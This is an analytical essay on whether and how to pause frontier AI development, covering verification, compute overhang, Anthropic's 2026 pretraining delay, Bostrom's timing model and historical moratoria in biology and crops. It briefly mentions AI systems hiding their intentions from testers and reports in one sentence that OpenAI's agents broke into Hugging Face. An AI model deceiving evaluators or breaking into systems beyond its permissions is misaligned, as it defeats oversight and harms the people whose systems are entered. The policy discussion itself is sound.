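If a pause depends on trust, each side needs to know that the other has stopped. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rated how ready the tools for checking this were. It found no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments through manufacturers, inspecting data centres or confirming that a chip factory had shut down. It gave its lowest rating to devices built into chips that would report a chip's location or restrict its use.

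Shipment records and inspections could show how many chips a declared data centre holds and whether any have gone missing. Monitoring inside the building might distinguish training a new model from running an old one, and estimate the size of a training run, but it could not show whether the resulting model was dangerous. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) accept in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that computation is only an indirect measure of risk. They prefer it as a trigger because officials can count it before a model exists, whereas tests of dangerous abilities can miss a failure that nobody thought to test for. Regulators would still need to revise the threshold often as algorithms improved.

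Much of the important activity would happen outside the monitored buildings, where inspectors would not see smuggled chips or a secret cluster at a military site. They would also struggle to detect researchers developing a better algorithm, although Barnett notes that few people can advance frontier AI and that other countries might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret programme.

A cruder but better method is for governments to switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that no power is reaching them. This would also cut off the AI services people already use, so a pause would be far more expensive.

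Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The treaties suggest that rivals could agree to inspections of AI projects, but these would be harder to monitor because a model, unlike a warhead, can be copied onto a hard drive. However, inspectors would only need to catch projects large enough to overtake the countries that have stopped, early enough for those countries to respond. That is feasible while frontier training requires enormous data centres, but it becomes harder as algorithms improve.

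Checking a pause within one country is much easier. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors with extensive access inside the companies, backed by government enforcement, should be enough.

### Would progress pile up and then burst out?

Chips, data and better methods could accumulate during a pause, and developers could use them all at once when it ended. Supporters and critics both call this an overhang.

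Suppose governments forbade large training runs for two years but allowed everything else. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the slowest of the rates given earlier, a developer could resume with the equivalent of 90 times as much computation as before. Without the pause, developers would have reached that level through a series of intermediate models and could have learned from each one's failures.

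The AI Futures Project favours slowing down, but it calls unused computing power "dry tinder" and warns that AI could advance very quickly if an international agreement collapsed. It worries less about a short pause in one country, because chips would have less time to build up.

One answer is to stop computing hardware from accumulating. Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium on producing new AI chips, which only a few dozen advanced factories can make. Rival states could easily check that those factories were idle. Sanders's data centre bill takes a similar approach. Neither measure would stop algorithms from improving, and Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months would also need some limits on research.

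Governments could also end a pause in stages by gradually raising the limit on training. This would remove much of the danger from an overhang if the pause ended as planned, but it would not help if a government withdrew from the agreement. An overhang is therefore most dangerous when an agreement is long and fragile.

### Does safety research need more advanced models?

Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers cannot study the failures of a system that does not exist. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

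He thinks the objection is no longer persuasive, because current models offer an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how alignment succeeds and fails. A pause on more capable models would leave the current ones available for study. Researchers could also spend the time on security, which does not require a newer model.

The objection still matters for when to pause. More capable models may fail in ways that today's do not, and may also be useful for safety research. The AI Futures Project therefore cares most about slowing down late, when AI is already doing much of the work of improving AI. Its members disagree about whether to slow development aggressively today. Some think this would clearly help, while others expect it to be neutral or slightly beneficial.

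A pause must also allow safety research without letting companies use it to disguise work on capabilities. The same experiment can make a model both easier to control and more capable, and a regulator will often know less about it than the company does. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to devote perhaps 25% of their computing power to safety research and to publish nearly all the results. A company that used this share to improve capabilities would then pay for all of the research while its competitors benefited from it.

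### What one company's delay achieved

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The delay would last at least six weeks and was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. No incident had prompted it, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects on alignment and related problems.

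Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model to help develop more capable ones, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Its CEO, Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time these measures and some broader ones would buy:

| Measure | Estimated effect |
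|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later; automation of nearly all white-collar work, about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 day wait after each new model | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |
| Halt in the United States alone | China catches up in about a year |
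| International agreement | Years, possibly decades, of extra time |

The figures for the delay and the waits are medians from a computer model, and Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports broadly similar results for the waits, with a 60-day wait delaying the arrival of superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delaying it by 37 days. These results are not independent confirmation because they come from the same forecasting model.

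A six-week delay gains only two or three days because Anthropic continues its research. Its staff can still run experiments, improve algorithms and work with the models they already have. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot easily rule that out, although the independent evaluators now working inside the company might be able to.

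The estimate does not show that a coordinated pause would achieve little, because such a pause could stop capabilities research as well as pretraining and would apply to competitors. Multiplying two or three days by the number of participating companies would not give the pause's effect, since that calculation assumes the companies all postpone the same stage while continuing their research. Lifland, who reported the estimate, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

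The figure also measures time rather than safety. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the benefit could be far greater than that of a two-day delay alone. A year-long pause could achieve less if companies did no useful safety work during it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, similarly told Fortune (2026) of earlier slowdowns that companies needed to use the extra time to put serious preventative controls in place.

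The estimate implies that a coordinated pause would gain little time if governments briefly postponed large training runs but left research alone. To gain more, they would also have to restrict research, which would be much harder to inspect than a data centre.

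## What would a pause cost, and could it become permanent?

A pause long and broad enough to make AI much safer would also delay whatever good advanced AI could do. New medicines would arrive later, and some people would die waiting for them. The losses would be far greater if the pause never ended, so the case for pausing depends partly on how likely that is.

### Lives lost and power gained

About 170,000 people die every day, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is roughly 62 million a year. A year's delay could lead to that many extra deaths only if superintelligence would otherwise have ended death immediately. If it would have prevented one death in ten, the figure is still about 6 million.

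The number of deaths caused by a pause in AI would depend largely on how quickly discoveries reach patients. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that drug candidates typically take seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval system, and warns that AI will overload this system unless governments reform it. If new drugs would have to wait for approval anyway, fewer people would die because of a pause. A reform that cut two years from drug approval could also make up for much of a two-year pause. The type of pause matters too. Medical researchers could keep using today's models if governments only banned training larger ones, but not if governments switched off the chips.

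A pause would also give power to whoever controls the exemptions. Bostrom fears that an exemption for national security would shift AI development from companies to the military, with less transparency and democratic oversight and more emphasis on destructive uses. It could also help a small group seize power. Amodei describes one way this might happen. A fully automated drone army could carry out unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse.

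An exemption for safety research raises a related problem, because officials would decide which laboratories could keep working with the most capable models. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but only if they pose one of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wants protections against political favouritism.

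### Bostrom's model

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He counts only people who are already alive, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it now, with a probability x of killing everyone, would then increase life expectancy if

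(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Developers can also wait, so Bostrom next asks when they should launch. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but people keep dying of other causes. If the launch comes after t years, people can expect to live for another

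E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the years they can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the years of life that follow. Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), p₀ is the risk of catastrophe from launching today, and r is the speed at which safety research reduces that risk. Life expectancy is highest when

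t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, it is best to launch at once. These are some of the waiting times:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The wait is longest when the risk is high and safety research reduces it slowly but steadily. Under the formula, waiting should stop once the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If the risk falls by 10% a year, waiting should stop when there is still about a 19% chance that everyone dies, because another year of safety research would then lose more expected years of life than it saved.

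The results change a great deal if people care less about the distant future, because most of the extra years lie centuries away. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately without discounting, but to wait 29 years if people discount future years at 3% a year.

Bostrom also considers a pause that begins only once developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most intellectual work. He expects safety research to advance fastest at that point, because researchers would have the system itself to study. In one scenario, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The best pause lasts 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%.

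If AGI is still five years away and the risk is 20%, the best course under a similar calculation is to reach AGI as fast as possible and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice depends on a burst of safety progress that he assumes but nobody has yet observed.

### What the model leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom ignores everyone not yet born, although many living people care about future generations. Bostrom's earlier work gave those generations enormous weight. In 2003, he calculated that a delay of more than 10 million years could be justified if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point.

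A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested how much it matters that the paper leaves out future generations, by supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for them. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the optimal wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%. People could still expect to live for about 1,000 years. Even modest concern for future generations therefore removes much of the case for a quick launch.

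Giving weight to future generations does not justify waiting forever, because other dangers threaten them too. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed those dangers against the risk from AI and was surprised by how easily accepting an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

Haggstrom's other main objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He doubts the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. But much of the world has no practical way to take part in such a decision, as is also true of germline editing.

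Superintelligence may not be the only way to live much longer. Bostrom agreed with commenters that better longevity medicine, or better methods of preserving people for later revival, would justify a longer wait, but noted that progress in longevity medicine had been slow. He left out the interests of AI systems. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts about a moratorium until 2040 on creating computers capable of subjective experience. Opinions were mixed but leaned slightly in favour.

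In his replies, Bostrom said that he does not think only existing people matter. He regards their interests as one part of a more complex ethical view, and as a better guide to how governments behave than concern for all possible future people. He added that the 97% limit shows when life expectancy would rise and does not make such a risk acceptable.

Bostrom wrote that his analysis did not by itself support any particular policy. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, expected people to cite Bostrom's paper in support of faster development anyway. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarised it in *Import AI 445* (2026) under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

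### Could a temporary pause become indefinite?

In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) warned that an AI pause might have no end. He saw a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years and had no fixed or predictable expiry date. By advanced AI he meant systems that could cheaply automate nearly all intellectual work. He described three ways this could happen:

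- Governments could write an indefinite halt into law, as many have done for human cloning.
- They could keep extending a temporary halt. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium in 2011 became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants.
- Regulators could make the rules so strict that almost nobody could comply. Americans may legally build nuclear plants, but the country's nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990.

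Matthew Barnett thought that governments would extend a temporary AI pause by default. A company could not strictly prove that its AI system was safe, perhaps not even after decades of research, because the system might hide its intentions from testers. People who feared for their jobs or disliked change could also take over the campaign and prolong the pause. The longer the pause lasted, the larger the overhang would grow and the more dangerous it would seem to resume.

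Bostrom adds that decision-makers might keep postponing a launch. If the people in charge were never very old or very ill, each new group would have its own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would normally prevent this, so he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion. He considers a company that pauses while ahead unlikely to stop for good, because its rivals will catch up. He thinks a government moratorium is more likely to become permanent, and a tightly enforced global ban more likely still, because nobody could continue.

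Matthew Barnett also thought that an indefinite pause would become harder to enforce over time. Any country that broke the agreement could become very rich, just as tax havens profit from undercutting their neighbours. He estimated that a training run of 10^24 operations, the limit later adopted in the draft treaty, cost only about $1 million in 2023, and he expected the price to keep falling. Maintaining a pause for more than a few decades might therefore require a global police state, and the damage to institutions could outlast the pause. He was unsure about brief pauses, and preferred licences for powerful AI systems and compulsory liability insurance.

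Matthew Barnett's critics replied that a pause that required a police state would probably end, because most governments would choose more AI development instead. Barnett accepted that his argument might show that an indefinite pause was impractical and therefore less of a danger. But he did not think a world police state was far-fetched, since about a quarter of the world's people already lived in closed autocracies.

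Another critic said that a pause need not treat all AI alike, since regulators could approve systems as researchers showed them to be safe and permanently restrict only the dangerous ones. Matthew Barnett did not object to lasting rules of that kind, but said that this was not what people usually meant by a moratorium.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about how dangerous AI is. Matthew Barnett thought the arguments for catastrophe were abstract and had little support from the behaviour of real systems, and he pointed to GPT-4's good grasp of human morality. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely can reasonably accept a larger chance that a pause lasts too long.

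### How the argument looks after 2025 and 2026

Matthew Barnett expected calls for restrictions to become more ambitious as AI improved, and they have. Sanders and Casar's September bill would permanently ban superintelligence. The data centre bill includes many demands unrelated to safety, which fits his warning that people with other aims could prolong a pause. Amodei likewise thinks public hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for broader economic anxieties.

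Strict regulation has also become a more realistic route to a long halt. Until recently, Anthropic mainly supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. Amodei now wants compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block or reverse their release, as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. If no model could pass the tests, the result would in effect be a moratorium. Limiting the government to four named risks would make that less likely, but one of the four is loss of control, which companies would find hardest to rule out.

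No government has halted frontier AI, and Amodei thinks that even the first government measures are at least a year behind the technology. If AI can replace human researchers in 2027, a law could delay advanced AI by ten years only if it took effect very soon. Slow lawmaking makes a long halt less likely to begin, though it would also make one harder to repeal. The lower end of Matthew Barnett's range is therefore now easier to defend than the upper end.

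His optimism about AI has held up less well. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was the kind of evidence about real systems that he had found missing. The danger is no longer purely theoretical, though the incident did not show that a catastrophe was likely.

### A break-even calculation

Even a small chance of permanence can account for most of the cost of a pause. In this illustrative example, a pause is worth having if

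fall in the chance of catastrophe × value at stake > yearly cost of delay × years + chance of permanence × loss from a permanent halt

Suppose the value at stake and the loss from a permanent halt are both 100, the loss from each year of delay is 0.5, and the pause is meant to last two years but has a 5% chance of becoming permanent. The right-hand side is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 6, so the pause must reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than 6 percentage points. The chance of permanence accounts for 5 of those 6 points.

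Halving the length of the pause would lower the threshold only to 5.5 points. Reducing the chance of permanence to 1%, perhaps with a law that expires automatically, would lower it to 2 points. The relevant figure is the extra chance of permanence that the pause creates. Matthew Barnett's estimate of 10% to 50% covers every route to lasting restrictions, so it would be wrong to use it here directly.

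The threshold also depends on whose interests count and on what a permanent halt would cost them:

| Point of view | Cost of two years' delay | Expected cost of permanence | Value at stake | Required fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 5 | 100 | 6 points |
| Great weight on future generations | 1 | 500 | 10,000 | 5 points |
| A permanent halt is no loss | 1 | 0 | 100 | 1 point |
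| Only existing people, with Bostrom's figures | 5 | 5 | 100 | 10 points |

For someone who gives great weight to future generations, both a catastrophe and a permanent halt become far worse, but a two-year delay does not, so the delay hardly matters by comparison. If they expected a later generation to lift the "permanent" halt, so that only a tenth of the future's value was lost, the threshold would fall to about half a point.

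Someone who thinks a permanent halt would be no loss needs a reduction of only 1 point. If they also believe that advanced AI would bring no benefits, they lose nothing from the delay, so any reduction is enough and they have no reason to want the pause to end.

With Bostrom's figures, the loss from each year of delay is about 2.4, because people have a 1-in-40 chance of dying before they can benefit. The delay and the chance that the pause becomes permanent then contribute about equally to the threshold.

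Whether a two-year pause would reduce the risk enough depends on the starting risk and on when the pause begins. If safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year, two years would cut a 20% risk to about 16%, which is too small a reduction in the original example, but would cut a 50% risk to about 40%, which is enough. If the pause began once developers had AGI, and safety research then advanced as quickly as in Bostrom's scenario, two years would cut a 20% risk to about 10%, which is also enough.

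## What happened when other technologies were paused?

The best evidence on whether a pause in AI would end comes from earlier pauses. Three large ones are over. In 1974 and 1975, scientists halted some genetic engineering experiments, and that pause ended on schedule. From 2014 to 2017, the United States stopped funding research that makes certain viruses more dangerous, which was about three times as long as planned. From 1998 to 2004, Europe stopped approving genetically modified crops, without ever setting a schedule for the halt.

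### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result inside bacteria. This technique, known as recombinant DNA, worried some of the people who had developed it. They feared, for example, that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In April 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, met a small group of scientists at MIT to discuss the problem, and that July they published an open letter in *Science*.

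"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", a 1974 letter, asked scientists around the world to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. It asked only for caution with other animal DNA. It acknowledged that the concern was about potential dangers and that there were few data on actual ones.

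The halt was to last until an international conference had assessed the hazards and scientists had developed procedures to contain them. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone complied with the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls the meeting "contentious and grueling". The participants could not show that the experiments were safe, because hardly anyone had done them, so they agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and scientists would continue to postpone the most dangerous work.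 Everything else could resume, about seven months after the letter appeared.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines for the scientists it funded. Local politicians were harder to satisfy, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused some experiments while a citizens' review board considered them. NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, as evidence grew that the usual laboratory bacteria were hard to make dangerous. By the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

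Scientists have since done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without causing any known epidemic. The danger turned out to be smaller than Berg and his colleagues had feared, which probably explains this record better than the moratorium does. The pause itself was short and covered few experiments, so it did less harm than the years of public controversy and strict guidelines that followed. In a television interview in March 1977, quoted by Distillations magazine, Berg said that calling for the halt had been right "in that time and place", but that he did not know what he would answer if he had to do it over again.

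The guidelines have lasted far longer than the moratorium. They were still in force in 2026, when NIH published a draft replacement that would cover all biological hazards. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH says the new policy would also remove unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk research. The public comment period closed on 19 October.

Critics of Asilomar object that the people who decided the experiments could resume were largely those who wanted to do them. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier. In AI, the equivalent would be a pause that ended when the leading laboratories agreed among themselves on suitable precautions. Such a pause might well end on time, but few people who fear industry capture would trust it.

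### Gain-of-function research, 2014–2017

Gain-of-function research alters a virus or other pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new species. Scientists use it to judge which viruses might start a pandemic, but an altered virus could start one if it escaped. On 17 October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*, the White House also asked scientists already doing such experiments to stop.

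The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* said the pause would last until the executive branch adopted a new policy on such research. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that officials expected to finish in 2015, but the pause lasted more than three years, until December 2017.

Waiting for scientific advice accounted for only about half of the pause. The government's biosecurity advisers delivered their recommendations in May 2016. The White House published guidance based on their work in January 2017, and the health department then took most of another year to write its own rules. The pause continued until officials acted, and they had other priorities, so the delay did not require anyone to oppose the research.

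The halt was also incomplete. NIH initially stopped 21 projects but later exempted 10, some because they might help develop treatments or vaccines. Other projects continued because officials decided the pause did not apply to them. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how, in mid-2016, an informal committee of NIH scientists allowed coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology to go ahead after privately debating whether they needed stricter scrutiny. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group and a critic of this research, but it bases its account on the committee's own emails. The episode illustrates the opposite danger to an endless pause, that an agency funding a field may be too lenient when it decides which projects a moratorium covers.

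Nobody knows whether the pause prevented an accident. When it ended, NIH added an extra review of grants for research that makes dangerous viruses more dangerous. The new panel considered only a handful of projects in its first five years. Critics thought that too many experiments escaped review, while many virologists thought that the prospect of review discouraged useful work.

### A second pause on the same research

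In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and promised a new policy within a few months. Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed by September without a new policy. The policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026.

The policy combines a ban with a moratorium. The ban has no end date. It bars federal funding for work on biological agents if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or changing which species it infects, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The moratorium covers "potential" dangerous research, which could lead to one of the same outcomes but might not. Scientists will be able to do this work once a new federal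 review body has confirmed that the ban does not cover their project. The body can therefore recommend funding an experiment only if it finds that the experiment is not dangerous under the policy's definition, however large the benefits would be.

The suspension will end when federal agencies have published guidance and established the review body. The policy gave them 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to create the body. Guidance with instructions for research institutions is due within 120 days, by 17 November 2026, and guidance with each department's own rules is due within 180 days, by 16 January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still described the flagged research as paused, 18 months after the suspension began.

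The government can prolong the pathogen pause just by working slowly, as with the pause in Sanders and Casar's superintelligence bill. The pathogen policy includes no penalty for an agency that misses a deadline. Under the policy, the review body should finish each review within 90 days "to the extent practicable", but there is no rule for what happens to an application if the review takes longer.

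Microbiologists mostly object to the scope of the ban. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy defines the prohibited research so broadly that it will make the country worse at responding to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather the government spent money on safer laboratories and training. Even some supporters of tighter rules fear that the vague wording will make it harder to know what the government will fund, as SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes. To limit the vagueness, the policy excludes outcomes that experts would consider possible but highly unlikely, but this helps only if the experts agree, and they have disagreed about this research for more than a decade.

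### Genetically modified crops in Europe, 1998–2004

The European halt on approvals of genetically modified crops is the clearest large example of a de facto moratorium. Under the rules of the time, a company applied to one member state for approval to sell a crop anywhere in the European Union. If another state objected, the national governments voted. If they could not reach a decision, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had to make one by law. The Commission's scientific advisers were generally positive about the applications.

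Approvals nevertheless stopped after October 1998. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling modified products and tracing them through the food chain. Together they had enough votes to prevent the required majority. The Commission had the power to decide alone, but it stopped using that power while public opposition was strong, so the default written into law did not help applicants.

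The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 that the EU had stopped approving genetically modified crops. The EU replied that there was no moratorium. In 2006 a WTO panel found that there had been one from at least June 1999 to August 2003, and that it had caused "undue delay" in breach of trade rules. The panel did not rule on whether the crops were safe. Approvals had resumed by then, so the ruling was of little use to companies whose applications had been delayed for years.

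The halt ended after the EU adopted the labelling and tracing rules. The governments still could not agree, so in May 2004 the Commission used the power it had previously not used and approved imports of a modified sweet corn. Several of the countries that had said they would end the halt once the rules were in place voted against the corn anyway. If the Commission had needed their consent, the moratorium would probably have continued.

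In farming, the EU's moratorium on genetically modified crops has largely persisted. The only such crop that European farmers now grow commercially is an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, before the moratorium. Since 2015, member states have been able to forbid cultivation without showing that a crop is dangerous, and more than half have done so. Research also suffered, and the European Commission reported in 2003 that applications for field trials had fallen by about three quarters since 1998. Public hostility would have discouraged some of that work anyway, so the moratorium does not explain the whole decline.

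Little evidence shows that the halt improved safety. Major scientific reviews have found approved genetically modified crops no more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. The halt did lead to labelling rules, which let shoppers avoid modified food for any reason.

More than two decades later, the EU has loosened its rules for crops made with newer methods such as gene editing. Such crops needed the same approval as older modified crops, a process that could take over ten years and cost up to €10 million, according to Food Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* (2026). On 17 June 2026 the Parliament accepted the national governments' text without amendments, and the Council of the EU (2026) treats the law as adopted. It will apply two years after it enters into force.

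The law will exempt modified plants from most of the rules on modified organisms if conventional breeding could also have produced their changes. Other modified plants will still need authorisation, and member states may restrict or prohibit their cultivation, as ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* explains. Inf'OGM, a French group critical of modified crops, calls the exemption the deregulation of the vast majority of "new GMOs".

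### Heritable genome editing

The five years that Lander, Baylis and their colleagues had in mind in 2019 are over, and support for a moratorium on making children from edited embryos has grown. In May 2025 three organisations of gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year halt. According to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), they repeated the call in November after news reports about companies that wanted to make heritable editing normal.

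The United States, European countries and much of the rest of the world already forbid heritable genome editing, as Flinn (2025) points out in *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing*, so the call has little direct legal effect. In the United States, the prohibition comes mainly from a clause in the annual budget. A moratorium could still matter in countries with vague laws or none, and it gives scientists a common position if governments reconsider.

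Laboratory research has continued throughout. In June 2026, *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (Knoepfler, 2026) described new work at Columbia University on base editing in human embryos, a technique that changes single letters of DNA. Knoepfler, a stem cell biologist, found the research exciting but thought its speed made a temporary moratorium on heritable editing necessary. Allowing research while forbidding use in patients reduces what is lost during a halt and lets evidence on safety accumulate, but it also means the technology will be much closer to use if the halt expires.

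The ten-year halt would probably not end on time. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, give three reasons for waiting at least another decade: unproven safety, a lack of medical need, and unresolved questions of ethics and governance. Better experiments could settle the question of safety. But medical need depends largely on the alternatives, and ten more years of editing research would not change the fact that most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already test their embryos and choose a healthy one. The organisations calling for the halt also have little reason to hurry, because their members mainly develop treatments that alter a patient's own cells, and a scandal over edited babies could damage that business.

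### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems might fail to recognise it and natural predators might be unable to digest it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

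In December 2024, an international group of scientists described these dangers in *Science* and called for a moratorium and a public debate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. They said nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some of the scientists had previously worked towards mirror life, and that they did not believe anyone was still trying to make mirror bacteria.

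Mirror life remains hypothetical in 2026, and some scientists think it is more than ten years away. But researchers are making more of its parts, including mirror enzymes, partly because mirror molecules last longer in the body and may be useful as drugs. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to create mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus.

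Most of the restraint on mirror life so far is voluntary. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells and that two philanthropic funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have refused to pay for such work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes an international code of conduct as a step towards firmer government action. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises American policymakers to start on laws and treaties now because they take so long.

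The United States has already gone somewhat beyond voluntary restraint. Its July 2026 policy on pathogen research classifies the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, and so denies it federal money. Privately funded scientists could still attempt it. The policy also does not restrict purely computational research unless it involves a foreign organisation or person on the government's list of concerns.

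The halt on creating mirror life has no end date, and hardly anyone has complained. Its supporters give up little, because mirror organisms do not yet exist, work on them employs almost nobody, and mirror molecules could serve most of their potential uses more safely. Frontier AI already has paying customers and huge investments, so the wide agreement on mirror life is a poor guide to how an AI moratorium would fare.

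### Why some pauses ended sooner

| Halt | Exit condition | Who could end it | Expected length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A conference assesses the hazards; scientists develop containment procedures | Scientists in the field | Less than a year | 7 months |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | New federal policy | Executive branch | About a year | 3 years 2 months |
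| Gain-of-function funding, 2025 | New policy, then guidance and a review body | Executive branch | A few months for the policy | 18 months by mid-November 2026 |
| Modified crops in the EU, 1998 | Rules on labelling and tracing | National governments or the Commission | None given | 5 years 7 months |

Anyone could see whether a conference had met, a policy had been published or a labelling law had passed, but a measurable exit condition was not enough to end these pauses quickly. The pauses differed more in how much the people in charge wanted to resume. The scientists at Asilomar had experiments waiting, while the officials who wrote the gain-of-function policies lost nothing when the policies were late, and the European ministers who blocked genetically modified crops were pleasing their voters.

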